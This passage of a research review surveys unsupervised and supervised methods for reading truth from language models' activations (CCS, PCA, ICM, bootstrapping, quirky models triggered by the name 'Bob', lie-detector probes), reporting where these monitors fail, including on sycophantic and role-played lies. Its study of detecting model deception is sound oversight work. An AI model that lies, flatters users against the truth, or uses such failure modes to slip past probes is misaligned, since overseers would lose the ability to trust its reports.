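The two texts in each pair now have opposite values, so a probe along this direction is consistent, and it outputs "yes" for every review marked "Banana". Subtracting the means does not prevent this, because the "positive" and "negative" groups both average 0.5. A linear probe can therefore implement the irrelevant probe of the first theorem. That Chinchilla has such a direction is a conjecture, though Laurito and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models represent combinations of this kind.

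Real reviews don't end with "Banana", so the next experiment used the opinions of a fictional character, Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whom everybody copies and gave her a randomly chosen verdict on each review. The probes tracked her verdict after one mention on Chinchilla and T5-11B, and after several on T5-FLAN-XXL. Plots of Chinchilla's activations show two large groups, one for each verdict, and within each group the positive and negative reviews form smaller clusters. The model still represented sentiment, but less prominently than Alice's verdict. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a feature for whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match would give the same results, so the probes need not have found anything as sophisticated as a belief attributed to Alice.

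In the third experiment, the model had to choose between two topics for a short passage, and the prompt did not state Alice's view of that passage. The prompt explained that Alice was an anti-capitalist who avoided saying "company", and it gave examples in which she answered correctly except when the passage was about a company. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on other topics, while PCA and k-means mostly stayed correct. T5-FLAN-XXL showed no effect, and the probes on T5-11B mainly learned whether a passage was about a company.

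This experiment comes closest to the worry about human simulators, because the probe has to pick up a point of view and not just a word. It is also the weakest of the three. Laurito and colleagues repeated it on three other models and got high accuracy from ordinary CCS. Their version of the second experiment also had a milder result. On Mistral-7B, Alice's stated verdict pushed most CCS probes to about chance on sentiment, but only a few learned the verdict itself. There is strong evidence that salient distractions can ruin the method, but much weaker evidence that it tends to find some character's beliefs instead of the model's own.

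### What the pairs do and what the loss does

CCS assumes that the network represents truth along a single direction, and that this direction is the most salient difference left after the group means are subtracted. Salience is how strongly a feature stands out in the activations, and researchers usually measure it by the variance along the feature's direction.

The original results already suggested this. When Burns and colleagues dropped their loss and applied PCA to the differences within pairs, accuracy was 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues credit Emmons with pointing out in 2023 that the contrast pairs might therefore account for most of CCS's accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two unrelated methods of the same accuracy would. Since PCA doesn't use the consistency condition, they took this as a sign that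 the condition contributes little.

PCA does use it, however, in disguise. Let X and Y be the values of the "yes" and "no" activations along some direction. Both average zero after the subtraction, so, as Laurito and colleagues show,

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY],

where E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the values lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA looks for the direction where this sum is largest, so it is no surprise that the two methods agree. What the near-tie does show is that a purpose-built loss gained little over a standard method once the contrast pairs were in place.

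Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the loss separately by training probes on Llama-2-7b with only one term at a time, using 30 seeds. On five datasets where full CCS was 87% to 100% accurate, probes trained only for confidence reached 81% to 100%, while probes trained only for consistency reached 60% to 70%. The consistency term, which expresses the logical rule, is therefore the less important one. Preventing the "0.5 to everything" solution by other means did not fix the consistency-only probes, so the confidence term must do more than block that solution. Schouten and Bloem found that it pulls the probe towards directions with high variance. Along a direction where the activations hardly vary, both outputs stay near 0.5 and add up to about one whatever the texts mean, so consistency there is uninformative.

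Consistency still helps in some cases. When Schouten and Bloem read the activation at the final full stop instead of at the answer, PCA was only 51% to 56% accurate on three of their nine datasets, while the typical CCS probe was 92% to 98% accurate. PCA had probably found a high-variance direction unrelated to the contrast.

Subtracting the means also assumes that the two answers are correct equally often, as they were in the datasets Burns and colleagues used. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) reports that an imbalance can make the method fail. This might be expected, because the subtraction removes more of the variance due to truth as the imbalance grows. If true texts have the value +1 and false ones −1, and "yes" is correct for a share q of the questions, the variance left after the subtraction is 4q(1 − q). That is 1 when q is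 0.5, 0.36 when q is 0.9, and 0 when every correct answer is "yes". An auditor whose questions nobody can answer cannot check whether the set is balanced.

### Repairs

Since the confidence term favours high variance whether or not the two texts in a pair disagree, Schouten and Bloem propose measuring disagreement directly. Their method looks for the direction v, of length one, that makes the sum over all pairs of

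(v·z⁺)(v·z⁻)

as negative as possible. Each product is strongly negative when the two values are far from zero and on opposite sides of it. Finding the best v is an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation with an exact solution, so there are no random seeds. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the seed, and the exact method scored 82%. It takes the luck out of the result without beating the best CCS probes.

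The calculation also returns a ranked list of other directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs disagree along it. On datasets where CCS was reliable, one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, while several were similar in size where CCS was erratic. COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, had two that stood out, and the top direction did no better than chance at picking the right answer. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme values and found that this direction tracked whether an answer was pleasant. For instance, after "A man cut in front of me in the long line", the answers "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him" fell at opposite ends. The second direction picked the right answer 70% of the time.

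This case is more worrying than "Banana" because nobody planted the distraction. It is also encouraging because the truth still ranked second, although recognising it took labels. A flat list of eigenvalues can show an auditor that the pairs differ in more than one way, but not which difference corresponds to truth. A strong enough distraction might also produce a single large eigenvalue that looks reassuring.

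Laurito and colleagues instead try to remove the distractions before training. Their method, cluster normalisation, first averages the two activations in each pair. This cancels whatever flips between "yes" and "no", including truth, and keeps what the two texts share. A standard algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages, which would put the "Banana" reviews in one cluster and the "Shed" reviews in another. Finally, the method subtracts the means within each cluster instead of over the whole dataset. In the "Banana" cluster of the earlier example, every "positive" text has the value 1 along the troublesome direction, so subtracting their mean leaves zero.

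They tested this on Mistral-7B, with these accuracies on the correct answers:

| Prompt | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with random words added | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Reviews with Alice's verdict | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| True or false claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| The same claims, answered by "Professor Smith" | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

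The repair recovers over half of the loss caused by random words. In the test with Alice's verdict, it helps CCS but barely helps PCA. It does not help in the last two rows, which adapt another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. In those rows, the prompt either asks plainly whether a claim is true or first describes a professor who is careful not to fall for common myths. Laurito and colleagues suggest that the prompt changes whose knowledge the model is simulating. The last column fits a simpler explanation, that the answers are equally easy to read with labels under both prompts and the professor description only makes them more salient.

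Cluster normalisation can remove "Banana" but not a human simulator. What most people believe about a claim flips between the "yes" text and the "no" text just as truth does, so it cancels in the average, doesn't affect the clustering and remains after normalisation. Laurito and colleagues state that the method cannot tell a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge.

Adding more consistency conditions runs into the same difficulty. After noticing that CCS varied a lot between runs, datasets and models, EleutherAI built its 2024 method VINC-S on the PCA version and added a reward for giving paraphrases of a statement the same answer. A probe that tracked popular opinion would earn that reward too. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to be general, because representing the beliefs of various political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each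 of those sets of beliefs is roughly consistent.

Burns's answer to this is that a model may represent only a few truth-like features, in which case one could list them all and then work out which represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be too many. The COPA result gives Burns's idea a little support, since the right direction was second on the list, but the dataset had known answers and the distraction was easy to identify.

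In *Discussion*, a post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) put the chance that CCS would not directly help to align AI systems above 95%, and the same chance for the wider family of consistency-based methods at 70%. That family has since grown to include methods that check a model's own answers against one another. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested techniques on three realistic difficulties in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, but none did well reliably.

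## Consistency among a model's own answers, and tests on harder data

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) compares a model's answers to many different questions, whereas contrast-consistent search compares two answers to one question. Wen, Ankner and colleagues designed ICM for pretrained models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, 2025). ICM uses the probabilities that the model gives to "True" and "False" after a claim, rather than the model's activations, and searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others. Researchers then fine-tune the model on those labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

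### Labels that predict one another

Let D be a set of claims x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, … To test one label, ICM puts all the other labelled claims into the prompt and reads off the probability of the label in question. The sum of the logarithms is the set's mutual predictability:

P(D) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims).

This is high when the labels follow a rule that the model can pick up from examples. "Everything is true" is such a rule, so ICM also counts I(D), the contradictions among the labels. Researchers supply simple tests for these: two different answers to one maths problem cannot both be right, and A cannot be better than B while B is better than A. The full score is

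U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D),

where α, which starts at 50, sets the balance between the two parts.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: (1) lying is more harmless than honesty, (2) honesty is more harmless than lying, (3) hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and (4) writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. (Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works.)

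| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Contradictory pairs | Rule behind the labels |
|---|---|---|
| True, True, True, True | 2 | Everything is true |
| False, True, True, False | 0 | None |
| True, False, True, False | 0 | The dishonest option is more harmless |
| False, True, False, True | 0 | The honest option is more harmless |

Counting contradictions rules out the first row, and mutual predictability counts against the second. The last two rows give every claim opposite labels, so logical consistency can't distinguish them. ICM chooses the last one because the model already associates "harmless" with honesty. With CCS, someone has to decide which of the two groups is the true one, whereas ICM gets that from the wording of the claims.

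With thousands of claims there are far too many possible labellings to check, so ICM uses a search based on simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a step in the wrong direction to avoid getting stuck:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, or return to one that already has a label, and give it the more probable label in light of the rest.
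3. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and declines.

With α at 50, a change that reduces P(D) by 0.1 lowers U by 5 points. The search would accept that change 61% of the time at a temperature of 10, but less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 1. Bad initial labels do limited damage because the search can return to earlier labels. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on one dataset dropped only moderately.

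### Results against true and human labels

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models on new examples after they learned from each set of labels. The last column shows the best CCS probe's accuracy.

| Task | ICM labels | True labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
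| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested |

The blog task is closest to the situation the method is meant for, because people are bad at it. Five annotators labeled 60% of the test posts correctly, and 53.8% of the posts meant as training examples. Prompting the model with ICM's labels worked as well as prompting it with the true labels, and much better than prompting it with the annotators' labels.

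Wen and colleagues found that ICM's labels worked substantially better than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. This suggests that the models don't simply tolerate noisy labels, and that ICM's mistakes fit the model's own understanding of the task. Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of ICM to train a reward model, which scores replies during training, for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

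As with CCS, the logical rule contributes less than one might expect. Removing it made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every claim the same label.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues give reasons to discount some of this in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026). The consistency check for TruthfulQA used the true labels. It counted the labels on two answers to a question as consistent only if they matched when the true labels matched and differed when the true labels differed. One obviously false answer could therefore determine the labels of the others, so some of the 90.9% may be leakage. They also failed to reproduce ICM with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples.

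Bootstrapped few-shot labelling, a much simpler method, did nearly as well. It starts with the model's answers to the bare questions, puts eight of them in a prompt as examples, and asks again. The new answers serve as examples for the next round, which used up to 128 of them. The method does no search and has no score to maximise. It labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, whereas ICM took hours to label 256 because each step of ICM rechecks every label so far.

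On Alpaca, a single example with a *random* label brought accuracy within a percentage point of prompts with true labels, so much of the improvement must come from showing the model what the task looks like. On GSM8K the labels did matter. Accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels and 68% with true ones, and bootstrapping needed at least two rounds to make much difference. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that coming close to the performance achieved with a few thousand true labels is not a very demanding test on datasets like these.

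### Coherent with what?

ICM assumes that the wanted concept is already salient to the model and that the prompt is enough to identify it. Wen and colleagues built a task that breaks this assumption. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun and generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned it. The model had to label the better poem without being told that "better" meant the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, since mentioning the sun is not part of the model's idea of a good poem. In a post also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues accept that people still have to describe the task and that the method gives them limited control over the result.

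The sun preference was impossible to guess, so this failure is unsurprising and fairly harmless. It is more worrying when the prompt points to something coherent other than the truth. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) ran ICM separately for Democrats, Republicans and independents on questions from American opinion surveys. With ICM's labels as examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted a group's most common answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% with labels from the survey itself. The same search can evidently recover several incompatible sets of opinions, depending on which group the prompt names. In a similar test on national opinions, however, ICM gave no significant gain over plain prompting for Nigerians or Russians.

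Truth and opinion are even harder to separate on moral questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) reports that ICM labelled everyday moral judgements with at least 81% accuracy on four models, where accuracy means agreement with the people who annotated the data. The result is useful for predicting common moral opinion, but it doesn't show that ICM elicits latent knowledge, because a human simulator would also score well.

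Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain where the missing supervision comes from. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under the pretrained model, which is closely related to ICM's mutual predictability. Suppose the model assigns a 30% probability to someone putting mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and 17.5% to mustard on burgers with ketchup on chips. The first pair is more coherent, even though mustard is the more likely choice for burgers on their own, and ketchup for chips. Coherence therefore depends on which answers pretraining has taught the model to expect together. Qiu and colleagues prove that a model closer to the process that generates the true answers gives a better worst-case guarantee, but they stress that this doesn't make coherence the best method in practice.

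Some evidence suggests that truth has an advantage here. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to hard maths problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A tiny model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them individually. But the honest solutions made one another more predictable than the deceptive ones did, so a score based on coherence ranked them higher. This may be because separate false solutions have little in common. A widely shared misconception, or a lie that a model tells consistently, would be harder to catch this way.

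### Three harder conditions

The datasets in these experiments mostly had balanced labels, clear answers and no feature more prominent than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed each of these advantages in turn. They used the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and 70B models, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

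They compared bootstrapped few-shot labelling, CCS and PCA with zero-shot prompts, prompts with random labels, and random probes. Prompts and probes with true labels showed the best performance a method could reach. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation by training a probe on an easy task with known answers, deciding which of two numbers is larger, and applying it to the hard task. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM, which takes more compute. For the unsupervised probes, they used true labels, which an auditor would not have, to choose which layer to read and which end of the probe's direction meant "true".

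Features more salient than truth may mislead these methods. Canavan and colleagues had them choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K question. To test for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with someone's stated view, one version of the prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost no more than 5 points when one solution had extra exclamation marks and other punctuation, and no more than 2 with a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. Cluster normalisation, which Laurito and colleagues proposed as a repair for CCS and PCA, made no appreciable difference with the professor in the prompt.

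In the next two datasets, the distraction occurs naturally. LIAR consists of political statements from a fact-checking website, with labels for accuracy and for political leaning that are unrelated to each other. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still sorted statements more by whether they were left-wing. In Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapping tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. These results contradict the assumption that the prompt is enough to pick out the wanted concept, since both prompts named it in plain words.

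*Few or no positive cases.* An auditor looking for rare misconduct may have thousands of harmless examples and no harmful ones. With similarly one-sided training data from GSM8K, CCS and PCA did at least roughly as well when all the solutions were wrong as when half were, but much worse when all were correct. The result for all-wrong solutions is unexpected, because both methods subtract the group means, which should remove information about truth when the correct answer is always the same. One possible explanation is that some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others, and subtracting an average leaves those differences in place.

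The other test used 3,438 sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. The methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones after training on data that was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. Results were already poor on balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute partly to salient features such as answer length. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which ignores the commands during training. It reached 0.87 on the 70B model but only 0.67 on the 8B model. The data also contained an unintended clue, since 58% of the safe sequences included a command written by a weaker model and none of the malicious ones did. A method could have used this clue to score higher, so the low scores are stronger evidence against the methods.

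*Questions with no factual answer.* Here Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with liberal and conservative statements about what society ought to do. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to political statements. They measured this by relative confidence,

R = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where Var(G) and Var(P) are the variances of the scores on maths and politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. R approaches 1 if the political scores all sit near the middle of the maths scores, and is 0.5 if the two sets of scores look alike. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method stayed below 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. If the averages are equal, an R of 0.6 means that the maths scores are spread only about 1.2 times as widely as the political ones.

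CCS failed by mainly separating maths from politics, partly because the dataset was artificial. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct, which is a more serious failure because the labels look like ordinary judgments about facts.

### Two attempted remedies

One remedy combines many probes in the hope that at least some of them track truth. Canavan and colleagues added up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, either random ones or successive PCA directions. In the consensus version, before adding a probe, they flipped its sign if it disagreed with the ensemble so far on at least half the examples, so that the probes would not cancel out. This assumes that most of the probes track truth, or at least that most of them don't track the same irrelevant feature.

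The other remedy adds easy labelled data. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe using the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on the number comparisons. They also combined the two remedies in an ensemble that gave more weight to probes that did well on the comparisons. The idea is that unsupervised methods find the concepts that stand out in the hard data, and the easy labels rule out the concepts unrelated to truth.

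Neither remedy was reliable. Ensembles of PCA directions avoided tracking political leaning on LIAR but still tracked toxicity on Civil Comments. On the computer commands, the 70B probe trained only on number comparisons scored 0.87, while none of the combined methods exceeded 0.75 when nearly all the training data was safe, so adding the hard data lowered the score. Easy labels also cannot rule out that a probe is tracking common belief, since everyone knows which of two numbers is larger.

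### Failures without a warning

An auditor with labels would notice these failures as wrong answers, but one without labels has only the method's own measures, such as U(D) or the CCS loss. Those measure coherence and confidence, and a probe for political leaning can have both. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such a method to find AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. The method might seem to work until the consequences of a missed case became obvious.

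He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model for confidence or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Accuracy first rises and then falls while the reward keeps rising, so a rising reward does not mean the model is improving. The training strengthens whatever the model already favoured, so it helps only where initial confidence tracks correctness. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the majority answers became less accurate before performance collapsed, and that excluding the wrong ones kept training stable. Identifying the wrong answers requires labels, as does stopping training at the right moment.

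*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why such training can reinforce a shared bias more than correct answers. A change that pushes all answers the same way, such as a preference for one value, earns reward on every problem, whereas learning the right answer to one problem earns reward only on that problem. More unlabelled data can therefore make a collapse more likely. The collapse disappeared when the researchers removed the shared direction and returned when they restored it.

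Testing a method beforehand on similar questions with known answers helps only if the test shares the difficulties of the real task, which nobody can fully check without labels for that task. Comparing several methods might also give some warning. On both LIAR and Civil Comments, at least one method disagreed with the rest, so an auditor would have known that the data contained more than one plausible concept. But an auditor who sided with the majority would have chosen the wrong concept on both datasets.

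## Probes trained where the truth is known: the quirky language models

A probe trained with labels on easy questions, which people can answer, has to work on hard ones too. It also has to work when the model answers untruthfully, even if it was trained only on contexts where the model answers truthfully. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues tested both kinds of transfer by training models to make mistakes whenever a particular name appeared in the prompt.

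### Alice and Bob

They prepared 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight models on each set separately, which produced 96 "quirky" models. The originals had between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. If the prompt mentions Alice, a quirky model answers correctly. If it mentions Bob, the model follows a rule that is often wrong:

| Question | With Alice, "yes" means | With Bob, "yes" means |
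|---|---|---|
| Is this sum right? | The result is correct | The first digit of the result is one too high |
| Is this review positive? | The review is positive | It contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | It lies north of the equator | It lies east of Greenwich |
| Did this person write this book? | The person wrote it | The person has the true author's first name |

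The model accepts 12 + 7 = 29 and rejects 12 + 7 = 19 when Bob is in the prompt. Each dataset also has a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or how few people live in a city. Mallen and colleagues labeled the easiest quarter of each dataset "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard".

They trained their main probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The correct answer and the model's output often differ on Bob's prompts, so the test shows which of the two a probe has learned to predict.

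"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" compares seven linear probes, each trained on every layer. Logistic regression finds the weighted sum of activations that best predicts the labels. Difference in means subtracts the average activation for false examples from the average for true ones and uses the result as its direction. Linear discriminant analysis starts from the same difference but gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot regardless of the label. These three probes read the last token of the question. Two more apply logistic regression and difference in means to contrast pairs, using the activations for both possible answers at once. The remaining two are CCS and its PCA version.

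### What the probes recovered

Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by how much of a gap it closed:

gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor, the ceiling and the best probe's score are all AUROCs that measure agreement with the truth. The floor comes from a final-layer probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from a final-layer probe trained to predict the correct answers on Alice's prompts. On Bob's hard questions, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

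| Probe | From Alice to Bob | From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

The averages combine very different results. In the harder test, the best probe recovered 92% of the gap on sentiment questions about product reviews but only 40% on science questions. On the two sets about capitals and authors, the models barely learned Bob's errors, so the floor and ceiling are nearly equal and the percentages mean little.

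CCS and PCA need no labels, so Mallen and colleagues also trained them on all the prompts, including Bob's. On Bob's hard questions, the score fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for PCA. Even these unsupervised probes seem to have done better when someone first picked out contexts in which the model was truthful.

### Why the middle layers did best

Early layers gave little signal of any kind. Probes on middle layers mostly followed the truth on Bob's prompts, while probes on late layers sometimes followed the model's output.

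The late layers still encode the correct answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained a final-layer probe on the correct answers to Bob's own prompts, it reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. But late activations also encode the model's upcoming output, and a probe may learn to predict that instead. In the middle layers, the model has probably computed the correct answer but not yet determined its output, so a probe trained there is less likely to learn the output by mistake.

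An auditor has to choose a layer without seeing how the probe does on untruthful answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used a rule that needs only trusted data. A layer counts as informative if

AUROC at that layer − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC at any layer − 0.5),

and the auditor takes the earliest such layer. The percentages in the table come from layers chosen this way.

Probes trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts also predicted his answers on Alice's prompts, where the model no longer gave them. So the models seem to represent both sets of answers whichever name appears. That might not hold for a model that plays thousands of characters, since the residual stream has limited capacity. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that a model keeps what one particular celebrity knows readable in most contexts.

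### Raising an alarm instead of giving an answer

An auditor may only need to know when to distrust the model. For this purpose Mallen and colleagues collected a probe's outputs from all layers into one list, x, for each question. From Alice's easy questions they computed the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the entries vary together. The alarm score for a new question is its Mahalanobis distance from that average,

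d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

which is large when the pattern across layers is unusual for a truthful, easy question. With the best probes, this score separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. Fitting the detector took no examples of untruthful behaviour, although training the probes underneath it took labels.

The detector seems to respond at least partly to the change in behaviour, rather than only to the name "Bob". It did less well on the capitals, authors and science questions, where the models behave almost the same for both names, and almost perfectly on nearly all the others. In practice, an auditor would also have to choose a cut-off, which a truthful model might cross when answering an unusually hard question.

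### The assumption, and a harder test of it

All of these probes assume that the model encodes knowledge the same way in trusted and untrusted contexts. A direction w that separates true from false when the model is truthful must also separate them when it is not. Being able to read the truth in both contexts is not enough, because the final-layer results show that a probe trained in one context can still pick up something else in the other.

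This assumption may be easier to satisfy in the quirky models than elsewhere. Each model learned one behaviour through light fine-tuning on a single task, and the untruthful contexts differ from the truthful ones by a name. Four papers from 2026 tested probes on larger models or on behaviour that is harder to classify.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and everyday ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four, but the probes scored only about 0.55, little better than guessing, on two kinds of lying.

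One was sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again with a biography in which the user claims, for example, a PhD from Berkeley and states a preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. For comparison, they kept the question and biography the same but had the user prefer the model's original answer. The model switched in 8.5% of cases.

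The other kind is called expectation-inverted lying. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects falsehoods and a *true* statement counts as the lie. A perfect detector of literal truth would score 0 under this labelling. The probes scored 0.55, so they tracked neither literal truth nor the user's expectation on these statements.

A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as a probe trained on that domain alone. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions at every level of generality, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them. This fits their data, but "truth" is a poor label for the shared direction, because that direction has to mark "Paris is the capital of France" as honest under an ordinary prompt and as a lie under the dishonest one. A label closer to "this is what the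 user expects" would fit both cases.

They also found a way to account for the pattern of transfer. For probe directions A and B and test data with covariance Σ, they computed

similarity = AᵀΣB / √[(AᵀΣA)(BᵀΣB)].

This measure, which is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, predicted almost perfectly how well probe A would do on B's domain (R² = 0.98). The ordinary angle between the directions predicted it much less accurately (R² = 0.56). The result is not very surprising, since a probe that ranks examples as the domain's own probe does will score about as well. An auditor cannot use the measure to anticipate failures on a new domain before labeling any of its data, because training probe B requires labels from that domain.

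Training a model into an assistant seems to make sycophantic lies harder for probes to detect. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on these lies in the pretrained versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same drop only when Ying and colleagues restricted the size of the probes' weights more strongly.

### A flat-earther who tells the truth

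In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models role-play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each character answered about 100 questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality. Each model also answered as a plain assistant, and the dataset has 8,916 responses in all. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, even if the character would believe the statement.

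Scoring each answer under the prompt that produced it makes the task too easy, because the prompt alone gives away the label. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that a "staunch flat-earther" now says that the Earth is round. They ran eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five of these and for a new probe of their own:

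| Training material | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the character's prompt | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Facts following an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
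| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two columns come from tests in which a likely confounder favors the wrong answer. In the likelihood test, the prompt contains wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so the model assigns a higher probability to another wrong answer than to the right one. In the compliance test, the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answer in the right brackets higher. The exception, a probe built from a single question about deception, ranked answers backwards in several of the other tests.

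Von Klinski and colleagues attribute the role-play failures partly to such confounders, but their results complicate this explanation. The probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt did worst of all on compliance, yet its score barely fell when both answers followed the character's prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests (the third concerned a character's private beliefs) but scored 0.17 under the character's prompt. Something else must be causing its errors, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge.

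They built the new probe from simple true and false statements, plus questions where the system prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. With those questions included, the true answer is no longer always the obedient one, so the probe's perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.98 under the character's prompt is more informative, though there too the false answer is the one that obeys the prompt.

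### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

In all these tests except the one on sycophancy, a well-informed reader could spot the falsehood from the text. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, also tested cases in which the same words are a lie from one model and honest from another. They define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false, and accept three grounds for attributing the belief:

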